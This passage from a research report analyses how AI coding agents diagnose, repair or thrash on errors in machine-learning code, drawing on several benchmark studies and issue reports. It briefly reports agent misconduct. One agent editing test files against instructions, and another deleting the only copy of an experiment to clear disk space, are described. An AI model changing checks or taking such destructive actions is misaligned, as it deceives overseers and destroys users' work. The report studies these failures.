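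Their findings on diagnosis are more useful for dependency errors. Kinniment and colleagues report that the agents frequently blamed the wrong cause, such as invalid credentials when the code contained a mistake or a package was missing. One agent had to make a phone call through the online telephone service Twilio and wrongly concluded that its credentials were invalid. Two of the other agents completed the task. Such a misdiagnosis can do more harm than a failed patch, because an agent that blames its credentials has no reason to check its packages. It may spend the rest of the run looking for new credentials when a single install command would have fixed the problem.

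Only one description clearly involves a dependency error, in which an agent that had to count the dogs in a picture got stuck trying to build packages from source. More descriptions show agents giving up too early. One agent stopped looking for Twilio credentials after a single guess, another gave up after issuing an invalid command, and a third dropped a fine-tuning task after some setbacks.

The agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative. If this carries over to training code, an agent should do fairly well when pip lists the two conflicting requirements, and badly when Linux kills the process and the log ends without an error message.

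METR later built RE-Bench, whose tasks are much closer to the machine-learning code this report covers. We can't give a rate of shape, memory or dependency errors for RE-Bench, and we can't use the 2023 results instead because the tasks, models and scaffolds are all different.

### Overloaded machines and missing packages

In 2024, Chan and colleagues concluded from MLE-bench that agents could score well on problems that well-known approaches could solve but "struggle to debug issues and recover from missteps". They published no breakdown by type of error, so their results don't show how often agents fix tensor shape, memory or dependency errors.

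Chan and colleagues found that agents in all three scaffolds ran commands that overloaded the machine's disk or main memory. The system then killed the process, and the run ended early. The machines had about 4 TB of disk and 440 GB of main memory, although the researchers limited OpenHands to 100 GiB of that memory. The prompts told the agents what hardware they had and how much time was left, but the agents made little use of this information and rarely wrote anything about how long their code would take.

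A crash like this is far worse than an ordinary GPU out-of-memory error because it ends the whole run. The agent has no chance to recover, and up to 24 hours of work may stop. A repair rate that counts only the errors an agent had a chance to fix would also exclude this crash.

One hardware experiment gives indirect evidence about GPU memory errors. In the AIDE scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts on the standard machine, 9.1% with no GPU, and 10.2% with two GPUs, and the differences are within the margin of error. A machine without a GPU can't run out of GPU memory, so such crashes probably prevented few medals, although slower training without a GPU may have offset the benefit of avoiding them. Chan and colleagues checked several logs from the two-GPU machines and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

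MLE-bench and MLAgentBench came with packages preinstalled, so dependency errors were very unlikely. An agent could therefore do well on both and still be unable to repair a broken environment.

*AlphaLab* (2026), a more recent account of failures in training code, describes a system in which language models plan and run long series of experiments. In one series, a language-model training "speedrun" with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 17 of 45 experiments (38%) produced no valid metrics. The main causes were bugs in the harness and failures of `torch.compile`, a PyTorch function that translates a model into faster code. The 38% is not a rate for shape, memory or dependency errors either, because a harness bug may not be the agent's fault and a `torch.compile` failure can have many causes. *AlphaLab* classes runtime errors in generated code as "self-healing", the mildest of its three tiers of failure,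 but even if the system as a whole recovered, many ideas did not get a proper test.

*AlphaLab*'s most serious tier includes unproductive loops in the choice of experiments. In a series on traffic forecasting, Anthropic's Opus settled on one type of model after about ten experiments and ran 40 more to refine it. It never tried the type that GPT-5.2 found to be stronger. An agent can waste a budget this way without crashing, so a reader who looks only at tracebacks would miss the problem.

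### How reliable the labels are

A trajectory shows the order of events. If an agent plans a large edit, hits a shape mismatch and then tries six patches, the edit is a plausible cause of the trouble. To confirm it, a reader would also need to know how many large edits went well. If 80% of the stuck runs began with a large edit, but so did 80% of the successful runs, the size of the edit would not explain why some runs got stuck. A better test would be to give the same agent the same task with a limit on the size of each edit.

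Successful runs therefore need reading too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that search for information and answer questions, found errors in the process of 36.9% of successful trajectories. The most frequent type of error, gaps in the evidence, was less likely to accompany failure than several rarer types. Similarly, in training code, a shape mismatch might be the most common crash but cause fewer failed runs than a rare memory error that kills the whole process.

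Similarly, a reader who sees an agent fail after forty steps may conclude that it was thrashing, when in fact the task was just hard. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 trajectories, most likely of agents fixing ordinary software. Studies had often found that failed runs were longer, but when Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for task difficulty, longer runs did better.

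Two people may also label the same run differently, since one reader's bad plan is another's failed debugging. For *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which covers ordinary software repair, four people labelled trajectories, starting with a pilot of 50, and checked their agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

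```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

For example, if two readers go through the same 25 CIFAR-10 runs and each marks 10 as stuck in debugging, both would report a rate of 40%. But if only seven runs are on both lists, the readers disagree about six runs and agree about 19, or 76%. By chance they would agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5, which is only moderate. The early readings of MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and METR's tasks include no such figure.

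Reading trajectories by hand is slow, which is one reason the samples are small, but early attempts to use a language model instead went badly. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the logs of medal-winning runs for cheating. It marked 14.1% of the winning submissions by o1-preview, another OpenAI model, as written by hand rather than produced by a trained model. People then reviewed every case it had flagged, across all the runs, and found that all of them were false alarms. The questions GPT-4o mini had to answer were also much simpler than whether an agent has understood a crash.

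*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a more careful attempt, in which language-model agents reviewed 500 failed trajectories from four general benchmarks. One of the labels, "repeated unsuccessful repair", is close to thrashing. It requires at least two attempted fixes, followed by evidence that the same problem remains. Ordinary test failures alone don't count. The reviewers had to support their labels with quotations from the record, and a check matched all 1,128 quotations to the source. This guards against invented evidence, but a reviewer can still use a real quotation to support the wrong label.

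The definition is clear enough for another reader to apply, but it is broader than thrashing. An agent that tries two fixes for a memory error and learns something from each would still get the label if the error persists. The sample also can't be used to estimate a rate for all runs, because it has 125 trajectories from each benchmark, although one benchmark had 365 failed runs and another had 2,318. More importantly, it contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded on the third attempt.

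## How often errors get fixed, and how to tell recovery from thrashing

An agent's repair rate is the share of errors in its runs that it eventually fixes. Calculating it requires logs of both successful and failed runs, and rules for what counts as one error and what counts as a fix. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reports a repair rate for machine-learning code and compares types of error, including memory and shape errors.

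### One agent's repair rate

MLRC-Bench has seven tasks from recent competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as merging several language models into one or predicting rainfall from satellite data. Each task comes with starter code spread over several files and a Python environment with the necessary packages installed. The agent can edit only the folder containing its method. It works in the MLAB scaffold on a GPU with 16 or 48 GB of memory and gets 50 steps and five hours, or twice that for rainfall. Zhang and colleagues analysed the logs of 56 runs, eight per task, by one agent built on gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro.

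The agent fixed 17.2% of the errors it hit when running code. Wrong tool arguments, such as invented parameter names, caused 11.5% of all its steps to fail. Even perfect debugging of the training code would not have prevented these failures, because they are mistakes in operating the scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each error and all the later steps of the run, and asked it to label whether the agent fixed the error, tried and failed, or moved on to something else. On most tasks the agent usually tried and failed. These labels may be unreliable, because the same model's reports of cheating on MLE-bench all turned out to be false, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it agreed with human readers. The instructions also didn't require a fix to preserve the experiment's purpose, so the model could have counted deleting the failing component as a fix.

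The rate also depends on what counts as one error. Suppose an agent encounters two bugs, fixes one after a single crash, and gives up on the other after nine. It has fixed half the bugs but resolved only one crash in ten. Zhang and colleagues seem to have counted crashes, since the model judged each error message separately. If so, a few long episodes of thrashing could make the rate much lower than the share of bugs fixed.

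The agent fixed out-of-memory errors more often than any other type, though those fixes took the most steps on average. It never fixed a `RuntimeError`, which in these runs was typically a shape problem, or an `AssertionError`, which can be a failed check that shapes are compatible.

This is surprising, because a shape mismatch usually takes seconds to reproduce. One possible reason is that an out-of-memory error has a standard patch, reducing the batch size, which often works. Having to reduce it several times would also explain the high number of steps. With a shape mismatch, the agent has to find which shape is wrong, in this case in a codebase it didn't write and mostly can't edit. Chance may also play a part, since the errors from 56 runs are spread over ten types, some of which may have very few cases.

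Import errors were among the most frequent, even though the packages were already installed. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the agent's habit of referring to modules that don't exist. An agent that treats such an error as a missing package will find nothing to install or, worse, find an unrelated package with the same name.

Despite its low repair rate, this agent had the best average score of the five models that Zhang and colleagues compared. It closed 9.3% of the gap between the starter code and the top human entry. The benchmark saves a copy of the code after every change and submits the version that did best in development, so an unrepaired crash uses up the agent's time but doesn't erase its earlier results. Giving up on a broken idea can therefore be a good decision.

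### Errors that follow from earlier mistakes

A count of crashes doesn't show which one led to the later problems. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 trajectories. Most came from Terminal-Bench, where agents solve tasks by typing commands. Another 565 came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and 102 came from BixBench, where agents analyze biological data.

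Two annotators read each trajectory independently. They counted a step as a mistake if it committed the agent to a decision, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Just looking at a file never counted. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which mistaken step came first. A third annotator settled the disagreements. Language-model judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench into families and labeled each one as a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Two judges agreed on that label with a kappa of 0.64.

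Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, more than any other family. But only 35% of them were new faults rather than results of earlier ones, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 75% of mistakes about tools and the environment. For example, an agent might wrongly assume that a certain version of CUDA is installed and then run six commands that fail. A developer who saw six bad commands in a table of errors might try to improve the agent's command syntax, when the agent needed to check the CUDA version before it started.

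After its first mistake, an agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. This measure is stricter than a repair rate in one respect, because an agent that corrects its mistake but later fails for another reason doesn't count. It is also more lenient, because any solved task counts, even if the agent did damage along the way. In one run that passed, the agent got the error "No space left on device" and made it go away by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

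Agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time on SWE-bench but only 19% of the time on Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because failing tests and tracebacks on SWE-bench reveal errors that the agents overlook. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the models tested, so feedback may explain only part of the gap. Across the benchmarks, agents noticed a mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven. They would probably miss a tensor that PyTorch broadcasts to the wrong shape without raising an error.

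Mistakes also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time on SWE-bench and 5.3% on Terminal-Bench. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering could arise because every step is more likely to be wrong on a hard task. If the chance of a mistake depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a streak of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average on SWE-bench and 2.4 on Terminal-Bench, and only 3% and 11% of streaks would reach five steps. Thrashing consists of those long streaks, which an average over all runs mostly hides.

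*MIRAGE-Bench* focuses on moments when an agent should realise that something is wrong. It calls a step erroneous if the agent overlooks a test failure or error message and submits its patch anyway. It calls a step repetitive if the agent makes the same edit or reruns the same command when the record shows that it should try something else. Both definitions depend on what the agent has already seen, so a person can apply them without guessing the agent's intentions.

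To measure these failures, the researchers froze trajectories just before such a decision and asked different models for the next step. GPT-4o clearly failed in 34.5% of the repetitive cases and 31.1% of the erroneous ones. Among the models with complete results, the rates ranged from 23% to 59% for repetitive cases and from 19% to 40% for erroneous ones. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the answers, and it matched human labels in only 76% of a sample of 160 cases from the whole benchmark. The rates also don't measure how often agents loop in ordinary runs, because the researchers picked moments where an agent was already in trouble, many of them in web browsing.

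### How successful runs differ from failed ones

Failed runs appear to be longer than successful ones, as we would expect if thrashing were the main reason for failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares three agents on two sets of software bugs. Failed runs were longer for every combination of agent and bug set, from 12.6% longer for SWE-agent on one set to 82.5% longer for OpenHands on the other.

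*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds the same pattern for every agent it covers, but the pattern reverses when it compares runs on the same task. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were 10% longer on average, and they were longer on 263 of the tasks. This comparison has its own weakness, because the successful and failed runs come from different agents. Perhaps the better agents simply take more steps.

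Crashes are also a poor sign that a run will fail. According to *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful runs by command-line coding agents recovered from at least one error. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. This gap may exaggerate the value of responding, because a successful run presumably stays recoverable to the end, which gives the agent more time to respond to something. Still, the result suggests that in many failed runs the agent never tries to repair the decisive error, so no thrashing occurs.

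*Wink* (2026) studies a system that detects misbehaving coding agents and sends them corrections. In a hand-labelled sample of runs that recovered, 39% had recovered from infinite loops. This figure is a share of recoveries, so it doesn't show how often agents escaped from loops. If loops were the most common problem that the system detected, they could account for the most recoveries even if most looping agents stayed stuck. Among the runs that didn't recover, the agent had disregarded the correction in 37%.

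### Signs of thrashing in a trajectory

Length and crash counts don't identify thrashing, so a reader has to look at what happens between patches. Most logs show whether the error changes, whether the agent gathers information, whether it names a different cause after a prediction fails, and whether it reverts failed patches, though each of these signs can mislead.

A changing error often means progress, but an agent that alternates between installing two incompatible packages also gets an error that differs from the last one each time. The reader can detect this loop only by comparing each error with all the earlier ones. An agent can also make progress while the message stays the same. If a network has two output layers of the same size and both need resizing, fixing one produces an identical message from the other. The line number in the traceback changes, so a useful comparison includes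 the location as well as the text.

Gathering information is a better sign, provided the information could affect the next patch. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, describe a user's report of a loop in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent tried to replace text that didn't exactly match anything in the file, so the edit failed. It then reread the file, tried an edit with the same problem, and repeated this until it ran out of steps or the user stopped it. Counting file reads would have made this agent look very careful. By contrast, an agent that changes one layer size and reruns a five-second test may be investigating efficiently even if it never opens a file, because each run is an experiment.

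If the agent states a cause, the reader can check whether a failed patch counts against it. Suppose the agent writes that the last layer expects the wrong number of inputs, changes that number, and gets the same error with the same two shapes. The error should have changed if the diagnosis was right, so the agent should either drop the diagnosis or find out whether the edit took effect. Blaming the GPU driver and then the PyTorch version doesn't help if the agent tests neither. Keeping the old diagnosis can be right if the patch contained a typo. Some scaffolds never prompt the agent for a cause, so the reader can't make this check from their logs.

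If an agent doesn't revert its failed patches, it may end up debugging its own repairs. Zhang and colleagues' agent rarely used its undo action, although it could also have reverted changes through ordinary edits. But a script can still crash after a correct patch because of a second bug. An agent that automatically reverts everything after a crash would discard the correct patch and might never have both fixes in place at once. For installed packages, undoing the last command may not restore the environment.

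Repeatedly halving the batch size is a harder case, because the same patches can be sensible on one machine and useless on another. Take the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the section on memory errors, which needs 24 GB before activations and about 1.9 GB more for each example. An agent starts with a batch of 128 and halves it three times:

| Batch size | Memory needed | On a 24 GB card | On an 80 GB card |
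|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 267 GB | crashes | crashes |
| 64 | 146 GB | crashes | crashes |
| 32 | 85 GB | crashes | crashes |
| 16 | 54 GB | crashes | runs |

The two trajectories look almost the same until the last run. In both, the agent keeps halving the batch size without checking anything between attempts or changing its diagnosis. This slightly lazy search succeeds on the larger card but can't succeed on the smaller one, where even a batch of one doesn't fit. The agent could find this out by going straight to a batch of one and running a full training step. If that crashes, no other batch size will help, and if it works, a solution exists. A reader who knows the memory budget can tell that the halving was futile on the smaller card, but it becomes thrashing only if the agent continues after it could have known this.

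A workable test therefore has to combine the signs over several patches. A reader could mark three or more failed patches in a row as thrashing if the error persists or an earlier one returns, and if nothing the agent saw or tried could have helped it choose between possible causes. An untested change of diagnosis or a buildup of unreverted patches would strengthen the case. The invented CIFAR-10 run at the beginning would count as thrashing, because the first error came back after several patches and the agent never looked at where the 1,600 came from. The threshold of three is a matter of judgement, and a lower one may suit a script that takes nine hours to fail, since two uninformative patches would waste 18 hours.

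The test can show that an agent thrashed on one task, but not whether it tends to thrash. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, offer a way to find out with a system that takes a failed run and a proposed cause, then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change things like the data or the output format. They use at least three such tasks and class the error as the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, or as specific to the original task if it never recurs. For shape errors, one could give the agent several networks in which widening one layer breaks the next, and see whether it patches the reported line each time.

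An error can be classified as an agent's behaviour even if the agent avoids it in most attempts, because it counts as recurring in a task if it appears in any attempt. For example, if an agent makes an error in 30% of its attempts and has three attempts at each of three tasks, there is a 73% chance that the error appears in at least two tasks and so counts as the agent's behaviour.

### When to stop patching

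A simple model helps to show how many failed patches should make an agent doubt its diagnosis. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose half of an agent's diagnoses are right, that each patch based on a right diagnosis works with probability 0.2, and that a patch based on a wrong diagnosis never works. The agent keeps the same diagnosis throughout. Then:

```
share of errors fixed within n patches    = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)
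chance of a wrong diagnosis after n fail  = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ)
```

| Patches tried | Errors fixed by then | If all have failed, chance that the diagnosis is wrong | Chance that the next patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 56% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 24% | 66% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 34% | 75% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 1.9% |

The agent can't fix more than 50% of its errors, however long it continues, because it misdiagnosed the other half at the start. After five failures, the next patch is half as likely to work as the first. If the agent made a new diagnosis that was again right half the time, the next patch would again have a 10% chance of working.

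An agent allowed ten further actions fixes 45% of errors if it sticks to its diagnosis. If it instead spends one action on a new diagnosis after five failures and uses the other four for patches, it fixes 53%. When a diagnosis takes as much effort as one patch and the agent can repeat the cycle as often as necessary, switching after four failures takes the least effort on average, though three or five are almost as good. If a diagnosis takes as much effort as three patches, it is best to switch after six. So an agent should be quicker to reconsider a shape mismatch, where printing the shapes takes almost no effort, than a memory leak that takes hours to trace.

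The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.2 probability that a right diagnosis leads to a working patch. If that probability is 0.8, a single failure raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to 83%. Many shape errors are probably like this, because once the agent knows which layer is wrong, it has only one number to change. If the probability is 0.05, which might suit a difficult memory optimisation, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is only 56% after five failures, so persistence makes more sense.

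The model also assumes that each patch is a separate attempt. An agent that makes the same patch five times has made only one attempt, so the chance that its diagnosis is wrong stays at the 56% reached after the first failure. Making the same patch again won't work even if the diagnosis is right. Thrashing agents often repeat patches, so their next patch can be less likely to work than the table shows, even though they have less reason to reject their diagnosis.

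A fresh diagnosis has to be fresh, too. After five failures, the old one still has a 25% chance of being right, so a replacement is worthwhile only if its own chance is higher. An agent that rereads the same history may well arrive at the same idea in different words. Looking at something new, such as the shape after each layer, should help more than thinking again about the same traceback. (Another option is to restart from scratch.)

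The assumption that patches based on a wrong diagnosis never work matters less for the decision to stop. If they worked 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong diagnosis after five failures would be 70% instead of 75%. The 50% ceiling would disappear, but a patch that works for the wrong reason may only have hidden the error. The model also leaves out what an agent can learn from how a patch failed. An agent that uses this information can sensibly continue for longer than the table implies.

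The same arithmetic shows why a repair rate can't identify an agent's problem. An agent that diagnoses half of its errors correctly but abandons each one after two patches will fix 18% of them. An agent that diagnoses only 18% correctly, but continues until every correct diagnosis has led to a fix, will also fix 18%. The first gives up too early, while the second wastes most of its effort on wrong ideas, so they need opposite remedies. Zhang and colleagues' 17.2% would fit either agent.

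### Reports from ordinary use

Users' issue reports describe problems with agents outside the fixed conditions of a benchmark. Chen and colleagues collected 32,373 such reports from four open-source projects: two ready-made agents (OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI) and two toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). They looked for bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the surrounding program handles it badly. After automatic filtering, they read 3,037 reports and found 255 of these bugs.

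Of these, 33 were retry loops, in which the agent repeats the same or an equivalent action until it reaches a limit or the user steps in. Gemini CLI accounted for 18, Codex for 11, LangChain for three and CrewAI for one. In 19 of the 33, the loop began when the model passed a tool an argument that the tool or the program couldn't handle, which suggests that many loops start before the agent begins debugging the user's code. Similarly, wrong arguments used up 11.5% of the steps in MLRC-Bench.

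The numbers partly reflect how each program handles errors. Gemini CLI often returns a tool's error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 bugs with unexpected arguments caused retry loops. LangChain often lets the error stop the program, and 11 of its 12 such bugs caused crashes. A developer could get rid of retry loops by making the agent crash at the first bad argument, but that would not make it better at the task. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop fills the model's context with failed attempts, which affects its later work.

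Some reports describe faults that could easily lead to thrashing in training code. In one session, Codex automatically shortened a long history and left out the edits the agent had already made, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, a command timed out and Codex killed the main process, but kept waiting for a child process that had survived. A surviving training process would also keep occupying GPU memory.

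Retry loops make up 13% of the reports, but we can't infer their share of all agent failures from that. The reports include no count of successful sessions, and people are more likely to report a loop that wastes their money than a subtle mistake they never notice. Chen and colleagues also kept only reports with enough discussion or a proposed code change, using a different threshold for each project. They filtered out missing modules and failed installations that stopped the program before it called a model, so their data can't show how common dependency errors are. The reports are much better evidence of how loops start, because users often attach logs and developers sometimes trace the fault.

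A single case can reveal a cause that nobody had thought to count, such as another program changing the agent's code. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a practitioner describes leaving an agent to improve a training script overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 five-minute training experiments. It kept nine changes and discarded 28, and three runs crashed. It lowered the validation loss by 5.9% and cut memory use from 44 GB to 17 GB. But each time the agent saved the script, a linter (a program that checks and tidies code) running on the same machine changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3.

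The agent checked its changes in Git, the version-control system, which showed the value it had chosen rather than the one in the file when the code ran. The experiments produced plausible numbers and no error message, so the agent carried on. The practitioner noticed only after experiments 30 to 38 had brought no improvement, and estimates that about four hours of computing were wasted. That estimate seems high, because all 40 experiments at the five-minute limit add up to only 3 hours and 20 minutes of training, though start-up and evaluation may account for the rest.

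This wasn't thrashing, because the agent saw no error and made no patches to remove one. The linter may not have caused the plateau. If every experiment had the overall success rate of nine in 40, nine failures in a row would happen by chance about 10% of the time, and improvements usually get harder to find as a script gets better. The practitioner doesn't report repeating the experiments without the linter.

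The case exposes a gap in the signs of thrashing, which all assume that the agent's patches reach the code that runs. If another program overwrites a patch, the patch's failure isn't evidence against the diagnosis, but the agent could treat it as evidence and abandon the right explanation. The practitioner plans to add three lines of code that check the file before every experiment. Printing the important settings from inside the running script would catch the same problem, as well as edits that never took effect or went into the wrong copy of a file.

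## Whether newer models get stuck less

The best direct comparison of an older and a newer model covers two that are both out of date by now. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR study, read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. They gave each run exactly one label:

| Why the run failed | GPT-4 | o1 |
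|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition fell from 39% of the failures to 6%, and abandonment rose from 26% to 50%. If the two agents were equally likely to repeat themselves, a gap in repetition at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The equivalent figure for abandonment is about 7%, so the rise in abandonment is much less certain than the fall in repetition.

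"Repeating failed actions" means doing the same thing repeatedly without progress, such as rerunning a command that keeps raising an error. The label is narrower than thrashing, since an agent that tries five different useless patches might not qualify. "Premature task abandonment" means stopping partway and submitting an answer that is nonsensical or unchecked. It covers more than giving up on a crash, because an agent may also stop early when nothing has gone wrong. A run that loops for a while and then ends with a guess could plausibly get either label.

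### What the labels can show

The runs came from a pool of 170 tasks, mostly outside machine learning. Of these, 97 are HCAST software tasks, which take a skilled person between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 are single-step tasks that take seconds, and only seven are RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks. Kwa and colleagues don't break the labelled runs down by task set. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, so it made roughly 56 runs on RE-Bench and 776 on HCAST. Unless the labelled sample favoured RE-Bench, it probably contains only a few RE-Bench failures. The labels also don't separate shape, memory and dependency errors from other errors.

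Some of the fall in repetition may be due to the scaffolds, which differed between the two models. At each step, GPT-4 wrote one command and its scaffold executed it. o1 wrote six candidate commands, three that followed its plan and three that ignored it, then scored each one twice, and its scaffold executed the best. Any model that has to write alternatives at every step is less likely to run the same command again. METR's staff wrote o1's scaffold because o1 and its preview version seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

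A larger share of failures also doesn't necessarily mean more failures per run. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4 fails 80 runs in 100 and o1 fails 40. At the shares above, GPT-4 would abandon about 21 runs and o1 would abandon 20, almost the same number even though the share doubled. Abandoned runs became more common only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4. Failures from repetition, however, must have fallen even faster per run than as a share of failures, because o1 succeeded at more tasks. In this example, they fall from 31 runs to between two and three.

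Neither number is a rate per error, so an agent could avoid the "repeating" label either by fixing every error or by not running into any. This sample, like the one in *PrefixGuard*, contains only failures.

Kwa and colleagues point out that o1's failures came from harder tasks. GPT-4 may have looped over trivial mistakes in tasks that o1 solved, which would leave o1's sample of failures with tasks where the agent can't easily tell whether its answer is right and submits a guess. It would be fairer to compare failures only on tasks that both agents failed. O1's success on the easier tasks would still count as an improvement, but o1 might be better at repairing mistakes or might never have made the trivial ones.

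### Fewer loops without better diagnosis

Contractors also read every run by every model in five groups of tasks where newer models did much better, including one group that involved training machine-learning models. Examples from these runs suggest that the models got better at changing their approach. On a small Python debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash, tried many times to fix the resulting syntax error and gave up. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet first added code in the wrong place, then made several command-line edits that produced indentation errors and duplicate methods. It finally rewrote the whole file, which worked.

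Claude recovered by rewriting the whole file, without working out why its edits kept failing. That is a good solution for a short file, but an agent that rebuilds a broken environment without finding the cause may install the same incompatible packages again.

In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another in their Python scripts. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run `file`, a standard command that would have identified the encoding. Trying each encoding once doesn't count as repetition under their label, and it may well succeed if the list is short. But the agent is still trying fixes without diagnosing the problem, so less repetition doesn't necessarily mean that agents have started to look for causes.

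### Valid submissions and planted bugs

MLE-bench gives a rougher comparison from 2024, but one that concerns machine-learning code. Chan and colleagues ran four models in the AIDE scaffold. Valid submissions came from 82.8% of o1-preview's attempts, 54.9% of GPT-4o's, 51.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 27.3% of those by Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They also report how many attempts produced any file at all, so one can split the rest into missing and invalid files:

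| Model in AIDE | No file | Invalid file | Valid file |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.6% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 15.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.1% | 17.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53.7% | 19.0% | 27.3% |

The models submit bad files at about the same rate. Nearly all of o1-preview's lead comes from runs that would otherwise have ended with no file. This could mean that o1-preview is better at debugging, since a run may end without a file because no draft of the code ever ran to the end. It could equally mean that o1-preview wrote drafts that ran the first time.

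An invalid submission is only a rough sign of failed debugging. The agents didn't always use the tool that checks a file's format, so some may have had a working model but misnamed a column in the file. Others overloaded the machine and lost the run. The measure also misses some failures, because an agent can abandon a crashing network, train a trivial model and still produce a valid file. GPT-4o in the MLAB scaffold made valid submissions in 44.3% of attempts but won medals in only 0.8%.

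A better test of repair is to give every agent the same broken code. *ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) includes 30 machine-learning development tasks, seven of which are debugging. Two of the seven involve shape mismatches, one when the model computes predictions and the other during training. The rest include losses that became "not a number" and the wrong normalisation for a pretrained model. None of the seven is about memory, and the environments came with the common packages installed.

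In the same simple scaffold, ReAct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four of the seven and GPT-4o solved one. Claude fixed both shape mismatches. GPT-4o fixed the one in the prediction step but not the one in training, though it did fix the training mismatch when it ran in AIDE. Claude's model fees were 29 cents for the training mismatch and 7 cents for the prediction one, which suggests that the training mismatch took considerably more work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the OpenHands scaffold, fixed neither mismatch, and in debugging tasks it often changed the test files after being told not to.

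Seven tasks are too few to settle much. Claude solved four, including the only one that GPT-4o solved. If a coin toss had decided each of the other three, one of the two models would have won all three a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's success rate is about 18% to 90%. Padigela and colleagues leave the variation between repeated runs to future work, so a second attempt might have given a different score. Both models also date from 2024, so the result shows at most that one model from that year debugged better than another.

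### Engineering without a loop

For 2026, the most relevant evidence comes from two research projects that agents carried out almost alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has changed since training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, more money to rent GPUs, and open access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

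The agents did all the engineering, including debugging GPU environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers. They often met obstacles in their environment and got past all but one, a bug in the OpenClaw scaffold that the researchers patched by hand. In the tabular-data project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing and restarting because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. In the personas project, the agent repeated its main experiment on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Experiments at that scale can easily run out of GPU memory, but the paper mentions no such crash.

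People who follow the field closely hadn't expected this. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the 11 who answered the question predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The prediction was reasonable, because in 2023 Kinniment and colleagues had watched agents fail to get a rented server running.

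The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses but discarded them after small, weak experiments. The agent in the personas project planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Automated reviews repeatedly found serious flaws, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

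The agents appear to have abandoned these ideas prematurely, but their code hadn't crashed. It ran, and they stopped because the result was disappointing. An agent that drops a hypothesis after one negative result on a tiny dataset needs to run a larger experiment, and a better traceback wouldn't help it.

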